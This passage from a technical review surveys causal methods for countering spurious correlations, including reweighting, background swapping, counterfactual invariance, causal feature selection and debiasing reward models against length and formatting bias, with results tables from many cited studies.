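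*Nuisances via Negativa* requires knowing which part of the input is meaningful. The researchers destroy that part, for example by cutting an image into small squares and shuffling them, then train a model to predict the label from what is left. If the shuffling has removed every trace of the animal's shape, any success must come from the nuisance, so the model's probabilities can replace p(y | z) in NuRD's weights.

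| Information used for the weights | Waterbirds accuracy (%) | Enlarged-heart accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| Randomly cropped image | 73.7 | 59.9 |
| Image with random noise | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| Image with shuffled squares | 86.9 | 77.0 |
| Image with the centre masked | 86.9 | 78.7 |
| True background or hospital | 87.2 | 81.7 |

The same approach works on text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one debiasing method scored 68.4% using sentences with shuffled word order and 69.3% using the known nuisances, compared with 63.6% for ordinary training.

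The corruption has to remove all of the meaning and keep all of the nuisance. Shuffled squares would still show a penguin's black and white feathers, so the weights would discourage the network from using plumage, as if it were a nuisance. Puli and colleagues show that the error in the estimated distribution is at most mε, where ε measures how far the predictions from corrupted images are from those based on the true nuisance, and m grows with the size of the weights. Measuring ε requires labels for the nuisance, which the method is meant to replace.

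### Making the missing photographs

If there are no cows on snow, we could make some. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a small network to find the object in each picture, using a few hundred pictures on which somebody has roughly marked it.
2. Cut out the object and fill the hole in the background.
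3. Paste each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and train the classifier on the results.

The AutoBackSwap method was tested on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training pictures of birds on the "wrong" background. Removing those pictures leaves no training examples for two of the four combinations of bird type and background. The results are accuracies in the worst-performing group.

| Method | With the rare pictures (%) | Without them (%) |
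|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Earlier augmentation method, with exact outlines of the birds | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92 | 92.2 |

This real experiment has the same positivity failure as the cow example. Methods that rebalance the data perform much worse as a result, while background swapping is barely affected. People supplied the missing information by marking the birds in 287 pictures, much as human judgement supplied it when researchers removed gender features from the classifier of professors and nurses.

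Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test, however, because its creators also made it by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The augmented pictures resemble the test pictures more than they would resemble real photographs. On the hardest version of Spawrious, in which an image generator drew dogs and backgrounds together, AutoBackSwap scored 64.3% in the worst group, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training and 79.9% for CLIP, a general model with no training on the task.

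The manipulation is also less clean than assigning a pill or a placebo. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers drew the outlines too tightly and left parts of the bird in the "background", though loose outlines did little harm. Some composites look unnatural because the method doesn't check whether the animal fits the scene. Researchers also can't cut out a nuisance such as a scanner, because it affects every pixel.

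For nuisances like these, researchers can use a generator to alter the whole image. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested this on chest X-rays with an artificial link between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They added one synthetic image for every real one, with the link reversed. When 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women were ill, the area under the curve rose from 81.8% to between 82.6% and 84.3%, depending on how the generator edited the images. When all the men were healthy and all the women were ill, ordinary training scored 50.3%, and newly generated images raised this only to between 51.1% and 51.8%. The generator had been trained on no images of healthy women or ill men, and unlike AutoBackSwap it had no outside information about which parts of the image showed the disease.

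Ibrahim and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding what else should change in an edited image. One holds the other variables fixed, one adjusts them according to their correlations, and one follows the arrows of a causal graph. In their graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. Adding or removing effusion should therefore not change a patient's age, but the correlation-based editor shifted the apparent age by 9.7 years on average. The causal editor shifted it by 3.8 years, some of which is probably measurement error. When the researchers changed lung volume, even the causal editor wrongly added or removed effusion about 30% of the time.

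Knowing the direction of the arrows hardly affected the final classifier's accuracy. Across all settings, classifiers trained with causally edited images averaged 81.7%, compared with 81.5% for correlation-based editing and 78.9% without synthetic images. Causal editing reduced differences between age groups more. But in a test on coloured digits with the arrows deliberately reversed, it only matched the worse of the other two methods for each change.

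Another option is to have a teacher, either a person or another model, check the edits. In *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, a generator alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and the teacher judges whether the edit changed the object. If the classifier now calls a cow a penguin only because the grass has turned white, the edited picture is added to the training data labelled as a cow, as *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Nobody has to name the nuisance in advance, but the teacher must recognise it when it appears. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports better results with this approach than with other methods on five datasets.

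In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared this method with Group DRO and others when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was very strong. It improved generalisation the most consistently, but Bender had helped to develop it, so the comparison is not fully independent. They also found that the validation data contained too few images from the rare groups for researchers to choose reliably between models or settings, a problem that affects every method here.

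### Swapping features between images

Lee and colleagues make the swap inside the network, so they don't need to produce a realistic picture. *BiaSwap* (2021) makes a similar swap in the images themselves.

Their network has two encoders. One is meant to represent the *intrinsic* features that define the class, such as the shape of a digit, and the other the *bias* features, such as its colour. The method assumes that the bias is easier to learn. The bias encoder trains with a loss that favours easy examples, while the intrinsic encoder gives more weight to images that the bias encoder gets wrong:

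W = (loss of the bias classifier) / (loss of the intrinsic classifier + loss of the bias classifier)

After 10,000 training steps, the researchers start shuffling the bias features among the images in each batch. The intrinsic classifier must still predict the label of the image that supplied the intrinsic features, and the bias classifier must predict the label of the image that supplied the bias features. The shuffling is random, but it applies only to what the bias encoder has captured, so any colour left in the intrinsic features stays correlated with the digit.

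| Version | Coloured digits, 1% unusual (%) | Faces, 0.5% unusual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.1 | 56.9 |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.0 | 59.4 |
| Swapping from the start | 72.3 | 61.3 |
| Swapping after a delay | 81.7 | 63.9 |

On the digits, swapping too early was worse than not swapping at all, because the encoders had not yet separated colour from shape. The face classifier judged whether people were young or old, and most of the women in its training data were young and most of the men were old.

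Lee and colleagues checked what the bias features contained. The bias classifier identified the colour of the digits 98.1% of the time, so the swap did randomise colour. It identified gender in the faces only 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. That check used a less accurate version of the network than the one in the table, and faces reconstructed from swapped features did appear to change gender. But if the bias features contained little information about gender, shuffling them did little to randomise it, and some of the seven-point gain on faces must have another cause. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to separate attributes completely when rare examples are very scarce and the attributes are as entangled as age and gender.

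## Does removing non-causal features make predictions more reliable?

Reweighting and background swapping target a particular nuisance. A more ambitious approach builds a predictor only from the causes of the label. If those causes work the same way everywhere, the predictor should keep working when the setting changes. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such methods, illustrates the idea with handwritten digits. A network trained on black-and-white digits does badly on coloured ones, but people have no trouble, because the shape that identifies a digit stays the same.

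### When the promise is a theorem

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the mathematical version of this promise before testing it. It needs three assumptions:

- The model has access to every direct cause of the label.
- The label depends on those causes in the same way in every setting, apart from independent noise.
- Settings differ only through interventions on the features, which can be of any size.

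Under these assumptions, the predictor that uses the true relationship between the causes and the label has the smallest possible worst-case error, meaning its largest error across all such settings. It may not do best on average or in a particular setting.

The difference is clear in an example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They reduce the prediction of skin cancer to two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

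Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

Each cause and noise term has a variance of 1. In a new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of t, while X₄ depends on the disease as before. The table gives the average squared error of linear models trained on plenty of data from the old population and tested on the new one.

| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
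| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The model with all four features beats the purely causal one until t reaches about 2.45. Adding X₄ to the causes is better still for large shifts, but it is safe only if you know that X₄ is stable. If both symptoms might shift by any amount, the two-cause model is the only one in the table whose error has a limit. The model in the last row uses only one genuine cause and omits the other, and it does worse than the full model at every value of t.

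Average and worst-case results can differ in the same way on real data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a method that was only competitive with others in average accuracy across settings, but beat all of them in the worst setting.

The advice to use only causes makes little sense for many deep learning tasks. A disease affects how an X-ray looks, so a diagnostic network that ignored every effect of the disease would have nothing to base a diagnosis on. Researchers call predicting a label from its effects *anti-causal* prediction, as opposed to *causal* prediction, in which the input affects the label.

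### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a definition that works in both directions. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. We call the predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when changing Z in this way never alters its output:

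f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

We rarely have both versions of an input, so we usually can't check counterfactual invariance directly. But it implies a pattern that we can look for in ordinary data, as long as Z or a good proxy for it is recorded. Which pattern to look for depends on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | Pattern an invariant predictor must show |
|---|---|
| The label affects the input | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
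| The input affects the label, and a hidden common cause links Z and the label | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The input affects the label, and the way examples were selected links Z and the label | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, if the link is purely spurious |

*Purely spurious* means that, once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

Predicting a film reviewer's star rating from the text is anti-causal, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Z is the film's genre, and replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" should not change the prediction. Suppose half the reviews are of romantic comedies and half are of horror films, and that 80% of the romantic comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews are positive. A classifier that always recovers the reviewer's opinion also satisfies the first condition in the table, because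 its output does not depend on genre once we know the opinion. If we wrongly required f(X) ⊥ Z, the classifier would have to call the same share of reviews positive in both genres, so it would get at least 20% of all reviews wrong.

Predicting whether readers will mark a product review as helpful is causal, because they decide after reading the text. Here Z is the review's sentiment. Suppose book reviews are always positive, shoe reviews are always negative, and half of each are detailed. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A model that uses only the level of detail correctly ignores sentiment, and its output is independent of Z. But among the helpful reviews, all of the negative ones are detailed and only half of the positive ones are, so requiring independence given Y would wrongly reject this model.

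Veitch and colleagues turned the two conditions into training penalties. The *marginal* penalty measures how much the model's outputs differ between values of Z, and the *conditional* penalty does the same separately for each label. (When weighting has already made the nuisance independent of the label, a model that satisfies the conditional requirement also satisfies the marginal one.)

In one anti-causal test, the language model BERT predicted the scores of Amazon reviews in which researchers had altered the words "the" and "a" so that the altered forms carried information about the score. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and at best 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to make predictions stable made accuracy very low. In a second anti-causal test, the model predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag,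 and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

The matching penalty also helped when the correlation changed. On the helpfulness task, the ordinary model did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and helpfulness reversed strongly enough. Models with the marginal penalty did better under this change but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

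Passing the test on ordinary data does not prove counterfactual invariance, because the condition concerns groups of inputs rather than individual ones. An invariant predictor is also not always the best choice. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful in every setting. An invariant predictor has to ignore the extra length because sentiment affects it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case error across settings with the same causal graph and overall label frequencies, if the link is purely spurious and a few further conditions hold. This result does not hold in general.

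### Spurious features that a model needs

Punctuation and the word "not" can both be spuriously correlated with a label, but a model should treat them differently. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish such features by the probability that they are necessary for the label and the probability that they are sufficient. Punctuation in a review is neither, so a model should ignore it. A negation is often necessary, so even a perfect model has to use it, but it is not sufficient because its effect depends on the words around it.

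Joshi and colleagues' distinction changes what counts as successful debiasing. They argue that it helps explain why a model's representation sometimes still contains a spurious feature after debiasing. If the feature is "not", removing it would make the representation worse. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the causal view of spurious correlations with a stricter one, under which no single word should predict the label, so "not" is as suspect as a comma.

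It also matters which change we want the model to ignore. Veitch and colleagues tested their method on MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negations are unusually common in the contradictions. The annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the task is anti-causal. Z can stand for a writer's intention to use a negation. A writer who keeps the label but avoids negation might write "The shop is closed" instead of "The shop is not open", and a good model should treat the two alike. Deleting "not" is a different intervention, which should change the prediction. On this dataset, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, while the marginal one did not improve on ordinary training.

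### Matching an effect instead of removing it

If a feature affects the label but a model exaggerates that effect, we could estimate the true effect and train the model to match it. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is clearly negative, but it is useful when the text is ambiguous.

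Let T be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and let X be the rest of the text. The target is the average change in the label when we add the feature and keep X the same:

τ = E[Y | X, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X, do(T = 0)], averaged over X

A model f can then train on its usual loss plus the penalty

λ (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma used a related method that adds or removes the feature in training examples and uses τ to decide how often the label should change too. Both versions assume that annotators assign the label after reading the text, and that the feature could be present or absent with any surrounding text. The second assumption is positivity again, which is doubtful for language because a word such as "kill" hardly ever occurs in a description of a happy event.

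Bansal and Sharma estimate τ by correcting an ordinary model's estimate with weighted errors. The weights come from a *Riesz representer*, a function that a network can learn directly. The standard correction instead divides by an estimated probability of the feature, which is unreliable when that probability is close to zero. In a test with a true effect of 0.50 and at least a 5% chance of each feature value, their estimate using BERT was off by 0.015 on average, compared with 0.174 for the ordinary model and 0.314 for the standard correction. With a 1% minimum and a smaller model, DistilBERT, their estimator's error rose to 0.156.

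The next table compares classifiers on two datasets. The suspect feature is the word "kill" in the dataset of possibly toxic comments and a high rating in the dataset of film reviews. The group average weights the four combinations of label and feature equally.

| Method | Comments, all (%) | Comments, group average (%) | Films, all (%) | Films, group average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
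| Effect matched to the estimate | 79.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Effect forced to zero | 78.9 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Feature deleted from the text | 78.4 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.2 | 67.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 |

For the comments, matching the effect was slightly better than forcing it to zero. For the film reviews, forcing it to zero gave a clearly better group average and almost the same overall accuracy. Negative reviews that contained a high rating remained difficult. Ordinary training classified 5.8% of them correctly, compared with 15.3% for matching the effect and 33.3% for forcing it to zero.

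The film results may reflect a problem with the causal graph, which Bansal and Sharma acknowledge is unknown for this dataset. They estimated that a high rating raises the chance of a positive label by about 53 percentage points. But if the label records the reviewer's own opinion, as in Veitch and colleagues' example, typing "8/10" into the text cannot change it, so the true effect is zero even though the rating is excellent evidence of the opinion. A feature's causal effect on a label can differ from its usefulness for predicting that label, so a model that matches the causal effect may not make the best use of the feature.

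A correctly estimated effect may also be undesirable. For toxic comments, Bansal and Sharma estimated an effect of 22 percentage points for the word "gay" and 13 for "black", which may indicate biased annotators. A classifier that matched these effects would copy the bias, so they recommend setting the target effect to zero in such cases.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, use a similar penalty to avoid deciding in advance which attributes are spurious. Their method, AutoACER, estimates the effect of every recorded attribute and trains the classifier to match these estimates. They prove that an attribute's effect can be identified from the data in two cases. In the first, the label depends only on the observed input, and we know how changing the attribute would change the input. In the second, the data include every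 attribute that affects the label. They give no guarantee for anti-causal data.

The estimates were least accurate where the method is needed most. Each attribute in the table should have an effect of zero. The columns show how often the attribute agrees with the label or with a cause of the label, and 0.5 means no correlation.

| Attribute | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious word in synthetic text, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
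| The same, confounder not recorded | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Rotation of handwritten digits | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Race of a tweet's author, when predicting sentiment | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues argue that the method works despite such errors because the estimates only need to rank the attributes correctly. Their proof covers a linear classifier whose features already separate the causal attributes from the spurious ones. The penalty on each feature's weight is proportional to 1 / |estimated effect|, so estimates of 0.4 for a causal feature and 0.2 for a spurious one give penalties of 2.5 and 5. With one feature of each kind and a strong enough penalty, the best classifier drops the spurious feature.

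That penalty differs from the one in the general method, which pulls the model towards the estimate. An estimate of 0.37 for race therefore trains the classifier to let race affect its predictions. In the experiments with digits and tweets, AutoACER still depended less on the spurious attribute than the other methods did, with similar accuracy to most of them. Training towards a wrong estimate can reduce the attribute's effect if ordinary training would have made it larger.

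### Sixteen tests on tables of data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether removing non-causal features makes predictions more reliable, using 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with named columns, such as age and education, so the researchers could use published research to judge which columns were causes of the outcome. In each task, the test data came from a naturally different setting than the training data. In the diabetes task, for example, the test data came from people of a different race.

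For each task, the study compared three sets of features. The *causal* set contained only features that almost certainly affect the label and are unlikely to be affected by it, such as education and past smoking in the diabetes task. The *arguably causal* set added features such as obesity, which may be both a cause and a consequence of diabetes. The third set contained all the features, including consequences of diabetes such as high blood pressure. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models.

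| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did all features give the best accuracy in the new setting? | Yes in 16 of 16 tasks, within the margin of error |
| Did accuracy fall significantly less with all features than with causal ones? | Yes in 7 of 16 |
| Did the causal models do little more than predict the commonest label? | Often in 7 of 16 |
| Did adding consequences of the label to the causes help? | Yes in 5 of 5 |
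| Did special causal training methods beat ordinary models given the arguably causal features? | No in 8 of 8 |

Hospital mortality was the only task in which accuracy dropped less with the causal features, and there the model simply predicted the most common label. A small drop alone is not evidence of a good predictor, because a model that ignores its input is also very stable.

Some of these comparisons were lopsided. The causal set for hospital mortality had only 5 of the 7,491 features, so it was bound to lose much information. But the arguably causal set for that task had 1,445, and the arguably causal sets did not beat the full set in any of the 16 tasks. The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. None did significantly better than the full set, except in a task about whether pupils would answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill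 the question tested improved accuracy in the new setting, although the skill is almost certainly a cause of the result.

Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation for why using all the features works. If settings differ only in how common each combination of features is, and people with the same features have the same chance of each label everywhere, then the best possible classifier in one setting is also the best in all the others. They question whether the assumptions behind the theorem about worst-case error are realistic for data like these, but they do not dispute the theorem itself.

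### What defenders of causal prediction reply

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were the ones whose relationship with the label changed most between settings, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many non-causal features, that relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, either of which would mean that the theorem does not apply.

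They also argue that the shifts were too mild for causal features to show their advantage, and demonstrate this with simulated data:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better. When s became −1, the causal model did. If x and r are independent with an average of zero, and v is the variance of b · r, the errors are easy to work out:

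| | s = 1 in the test | s = −1 in the test |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 1 | 1 + 4v |
| Causal feature only | 1 + v | 1 + v |

The simulation supports the undisputed point that causal features predict better when every other relationship reverses, but it does not measure how often such reversals occur outside benchmarks designed to produce them, such as VQA-CP.

The point about unmeasured causes is stronger. The skin-cancer example supports it, since a model with only one of the two causes did worse than the full model at every size of shift. But the point also weakens the practical case for causal prediction, because real datasets rarely contain every cause of the label. Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether each feature was stable before including it. If researchers have to check this anyway, they could select stable features directly, including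 non-causal ones.

Checking whether removing non-causal features makes predictions more reliable requires data from varied settings. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that training data from a few settings cannot confirm the conditions that would guarantee success in new ones. They also argue that methods that force a network's representations to look alike in every setting can discard information the network needs to predict the label. This would help explain why such methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training.

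### A few examples from the new setting

People who deploy a model can often label a few examples from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues asked whether causal knowledge still helps in that case. They studied linear models with plentiful data from the old setting and n labelled examples from the new one. The causal knowledge is a list of feature sets that might be stable. They fitted a model for each set on the old data, then used the new examples to choose among the models or combine them.

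The number of new examples needed depends on the *margin* Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and a worse one in the new setting. With two candidates, about 1/Δ new examples are enough to match the better one, provided that it predicts well and n is above a minimum that depends on the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ examples, no method can reliably avoid an extra error of the order of Δ. If the candidates' errors differ by 0.01, we need about 100 examples to benefit from the better one, though choosing the worse one would add only 0.01 to the error.

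In the skin-cancer example, the gap between the full model and the stable models grows with t², so a few examples are enough to rule out the full model after a large shift. The gap between the two stable models is always 1/2, so a larger shift doesn't make it easier to choose between them. For medium-sized shifts, the procedure did worse than the best stable model with four new examples, but came much closer to it with eight.

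The procedure first discards any candidate that looks clearly worse than a model trained only on the new examples, and uses that model if no candidate remains. This limits the harm a mistaken causal graph can do.

Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on gene activity data, where many causes are unobserved. A standard test for stable feature sets rejected every candidate, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets, with no causal knowledge.

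## How are unwanted effects blocked in language models and reward models?

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. It usually learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have compared, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. If r is the score, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The preferred answer in the training pairs is often the longer or better-formatted one, so a reward model may learn to reward length and formatting for their own sake. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives an example with two explanations of why leaves change colour. One is long, uses bold text and blames an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. FsfairX, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored the false answer slightly higher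 (−3.03 against −3.05).

### What role does length play?

Length can have at least three roles in a causal graph, and each calls for a different *estimand*, the quantity we are trying to estimate.

| Role of length | Example | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | A writer who plans a long answer has more room for bullet points, and length itself raises the score | Total effect of bullet points, adjusted for length |
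| Mediator | One language model beats another partly because it writes more | Controlled direct effect (CDE) of switching models, with length fixed |
| Part of quality | The longer proof contains a step that the shorter one leaves out | Total effect, with no correction for length |

One answer can involve more than one of these roles. Suppose a worked example raises an answer's rating by three points, two because it helps the reader and one because annotators like long answers. Holding length fixed doesn't isolate the two points, because the example then has to replace other content.

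Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treated length as a mediator. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate at equal length. Telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

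The regression estimates a CDE only if nothing unmeasured affects both the length and the judge's choice, but the quality of the answer can easily affect both. If a model writes more when it knows more, the regression attributes some of the effect of that knowledge to length. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on the length term to discourage an extreme version of this, in which a developer cuts short the answers a model does badly on so that the regression attributes their poor results to length.

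Positivity also fails if a model always writes more than the baseline, because the data then contain no evidence of how good its answers would be at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out this problem and suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues that longer answers often win because they carry more information. It compares answers with references of similar length instead of adjusting for length with a regression. For answers that GPT-4 wrote to be concise, the win rate was 35.2% with the regression and 28.4% with the matched comparison. For answers meant to be of higher quality, it was 49.4% and 57.8%. The two methods fix length at different values, so they can disagree if length and quality interact, but a gap of eight points could change a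 ranking.

*CoLD* (2025) applies subtraction to reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Its causal graph treats correctness and length as separate causes of the score. During training, it combines a correctness score and a bias score as RUBi does, then drops the bias score at test time. This works only if the bias score captures the effect of length and leaves the effect of correctness to the other score.

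### Fixing neurons at their median

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, changes the inside of a reward model without retraining it:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench, a test of whether it picks the better of two answers. Record every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. Measure five attributes of each answer: its length, its paragraph breaks, its exclamation marks, its bold text and the share of its words that also appear in the question.
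3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between each neuron and each attribute. It is 1 if the neuron and the attribute put the answers in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.
4. For each attribute, select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
5. When scoring new answers, set the selected neurons to their median activations.

The researchers tuned k for each attribute on the same 500 examples. This selected 21,500 neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 1,900 in FsfairX, less than 2% of each model's neurons.

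To interpret this causally, take the choice between answers A and B as the treatment and the selected neurons as the mediator. If m(A) is the normal state of those neurons for answer A, and m* is the list of medians, then

TE = r(A, m(A)) − r(B, m(B))

CDE = r(A, m*) − r(B, m*)

The researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero, which gives a controlled direct effect (CDE) at a different m*, and using the natural direct effect (NDE), r(A, m(B)) − r(B, m(B)). The NDE is awkward for ranking answers because swapping A and B sets the neurons to m(A) instead, so the winner can depend on the order of comparison. A fixed m* avoids this by giving each answer a single score.

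The next table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct answer is sometimes the more elaborately formatted one and sometimes the plainer one. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. The length regression estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimated effect.

| Method | GRM, formatted answer correct (%) | GRM, plain answer correct (%) | FsfairX, formatted answer correct (%) | FsfairX, plain answer correct (%) |
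|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.7 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Length regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

The researchers emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of question, but it does so largely by changing very little, especially in FsfairX. On RewardBench, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 86.8%, while the length regression raised it to 90.1%. When comparing answers written by language models, FsfairX picked the longer one about 63% of the time with or without CIRM. For GRM, CIRM lowered that share from 54.9% to 51.7%.

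The results were better when the researchers used the reward models' choices to train a language model, Llama-3-8B. Applying CIRM to GRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% and the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters gave a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% and an ordinary win rate of 49.6%. Applying CIRM to FsfairX raised both win rates by about 1.5 points. Since CIRM had hardly changed FsfairX's preference for length or formatting, this smaller gain may have another cause or be due to chance.

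### Does correlation identify a mediator?

Setting neurons to fixed values intervenes on the network's computation, so CIRM computes an exact controlled direct effect (CDE) with respect to those neurons. But a correlation cannot establish that fixing them has the same effect as making the two answers equally long.

Suppose one neuron tracks the number of facts in an answer, another tracks the amount of padding, and the reward is 2 × facts + padding. Answer A has three facts and no padding, so it scores 6. Answer B has one fact and five units of padding, so it scores 7, although A is the better answer. If longer answers tend to have more facts and more padding, both neurons correlate with length. Fixing the padding neuron at the same value for both answers makes A win by four points. Fixing both neurons produces a tie. If we fix only the fact neuron because it correlates more strongly with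 length, B wins by five points instead of one.

A selected neuron may also have no effect on the score, and unselected neurons may still encode length. Most of the neurons with the strongest correlations were in early layers, so later layers may still recover length from the rest of the network. I therefore read CIRM's result as a CDE that excludes certain neurons, not as the effect of content with style held constant.

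Choosing neurons by their effects, as Vig and colleagues did for gender, would be more convincing. Researchers could pad an answer with empty sentences, patch each neuron's state from the padded version into the original run, and see how the score changes. This method requires pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute.

### Why rewrite an answer twice?

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to make pairs of answers that differ in one attribute, such as length or sentiment. They asked it to change only that attribute, but it often made other changes as well, such as correcting typos. They therefore had it rewrite the rewritten answer to restore the attribute's original value, then compared the two rewrites.

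In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model, but typos do. One review received these scores:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

If we compare the original with the first rewrite, beginning with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

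To see when this works, write the score as g(W, Z) + h(ξ). W is the attribute we want to change, Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ is everything that it may change by accident. For an answer that starts with W = 1, the second rewrite minus the first is

g(1, Z) + h(ξ₂) − g(0, Z) − h(ξ₁)

If ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the h terms cancel on average and leave the effect of W. This requires that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and do not interact with the attribute or the rest of the answer.

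As the researchers added more typos, the double-rewriting estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewriting and from simply comparing the two groups of reviews became increasingly wrong. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be close to zero. As they gradually raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%, the estimate from simple comparison changed greatly, the single-rewriting estimate drifted slightly, and the double-rewriting estimate stayed stable.

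For real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from the way people measured it. They print scores, ranging from about 0.08 to 0.17, for eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher than the shorter one with single rewriting but only 0.002 higher with double rewriting. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

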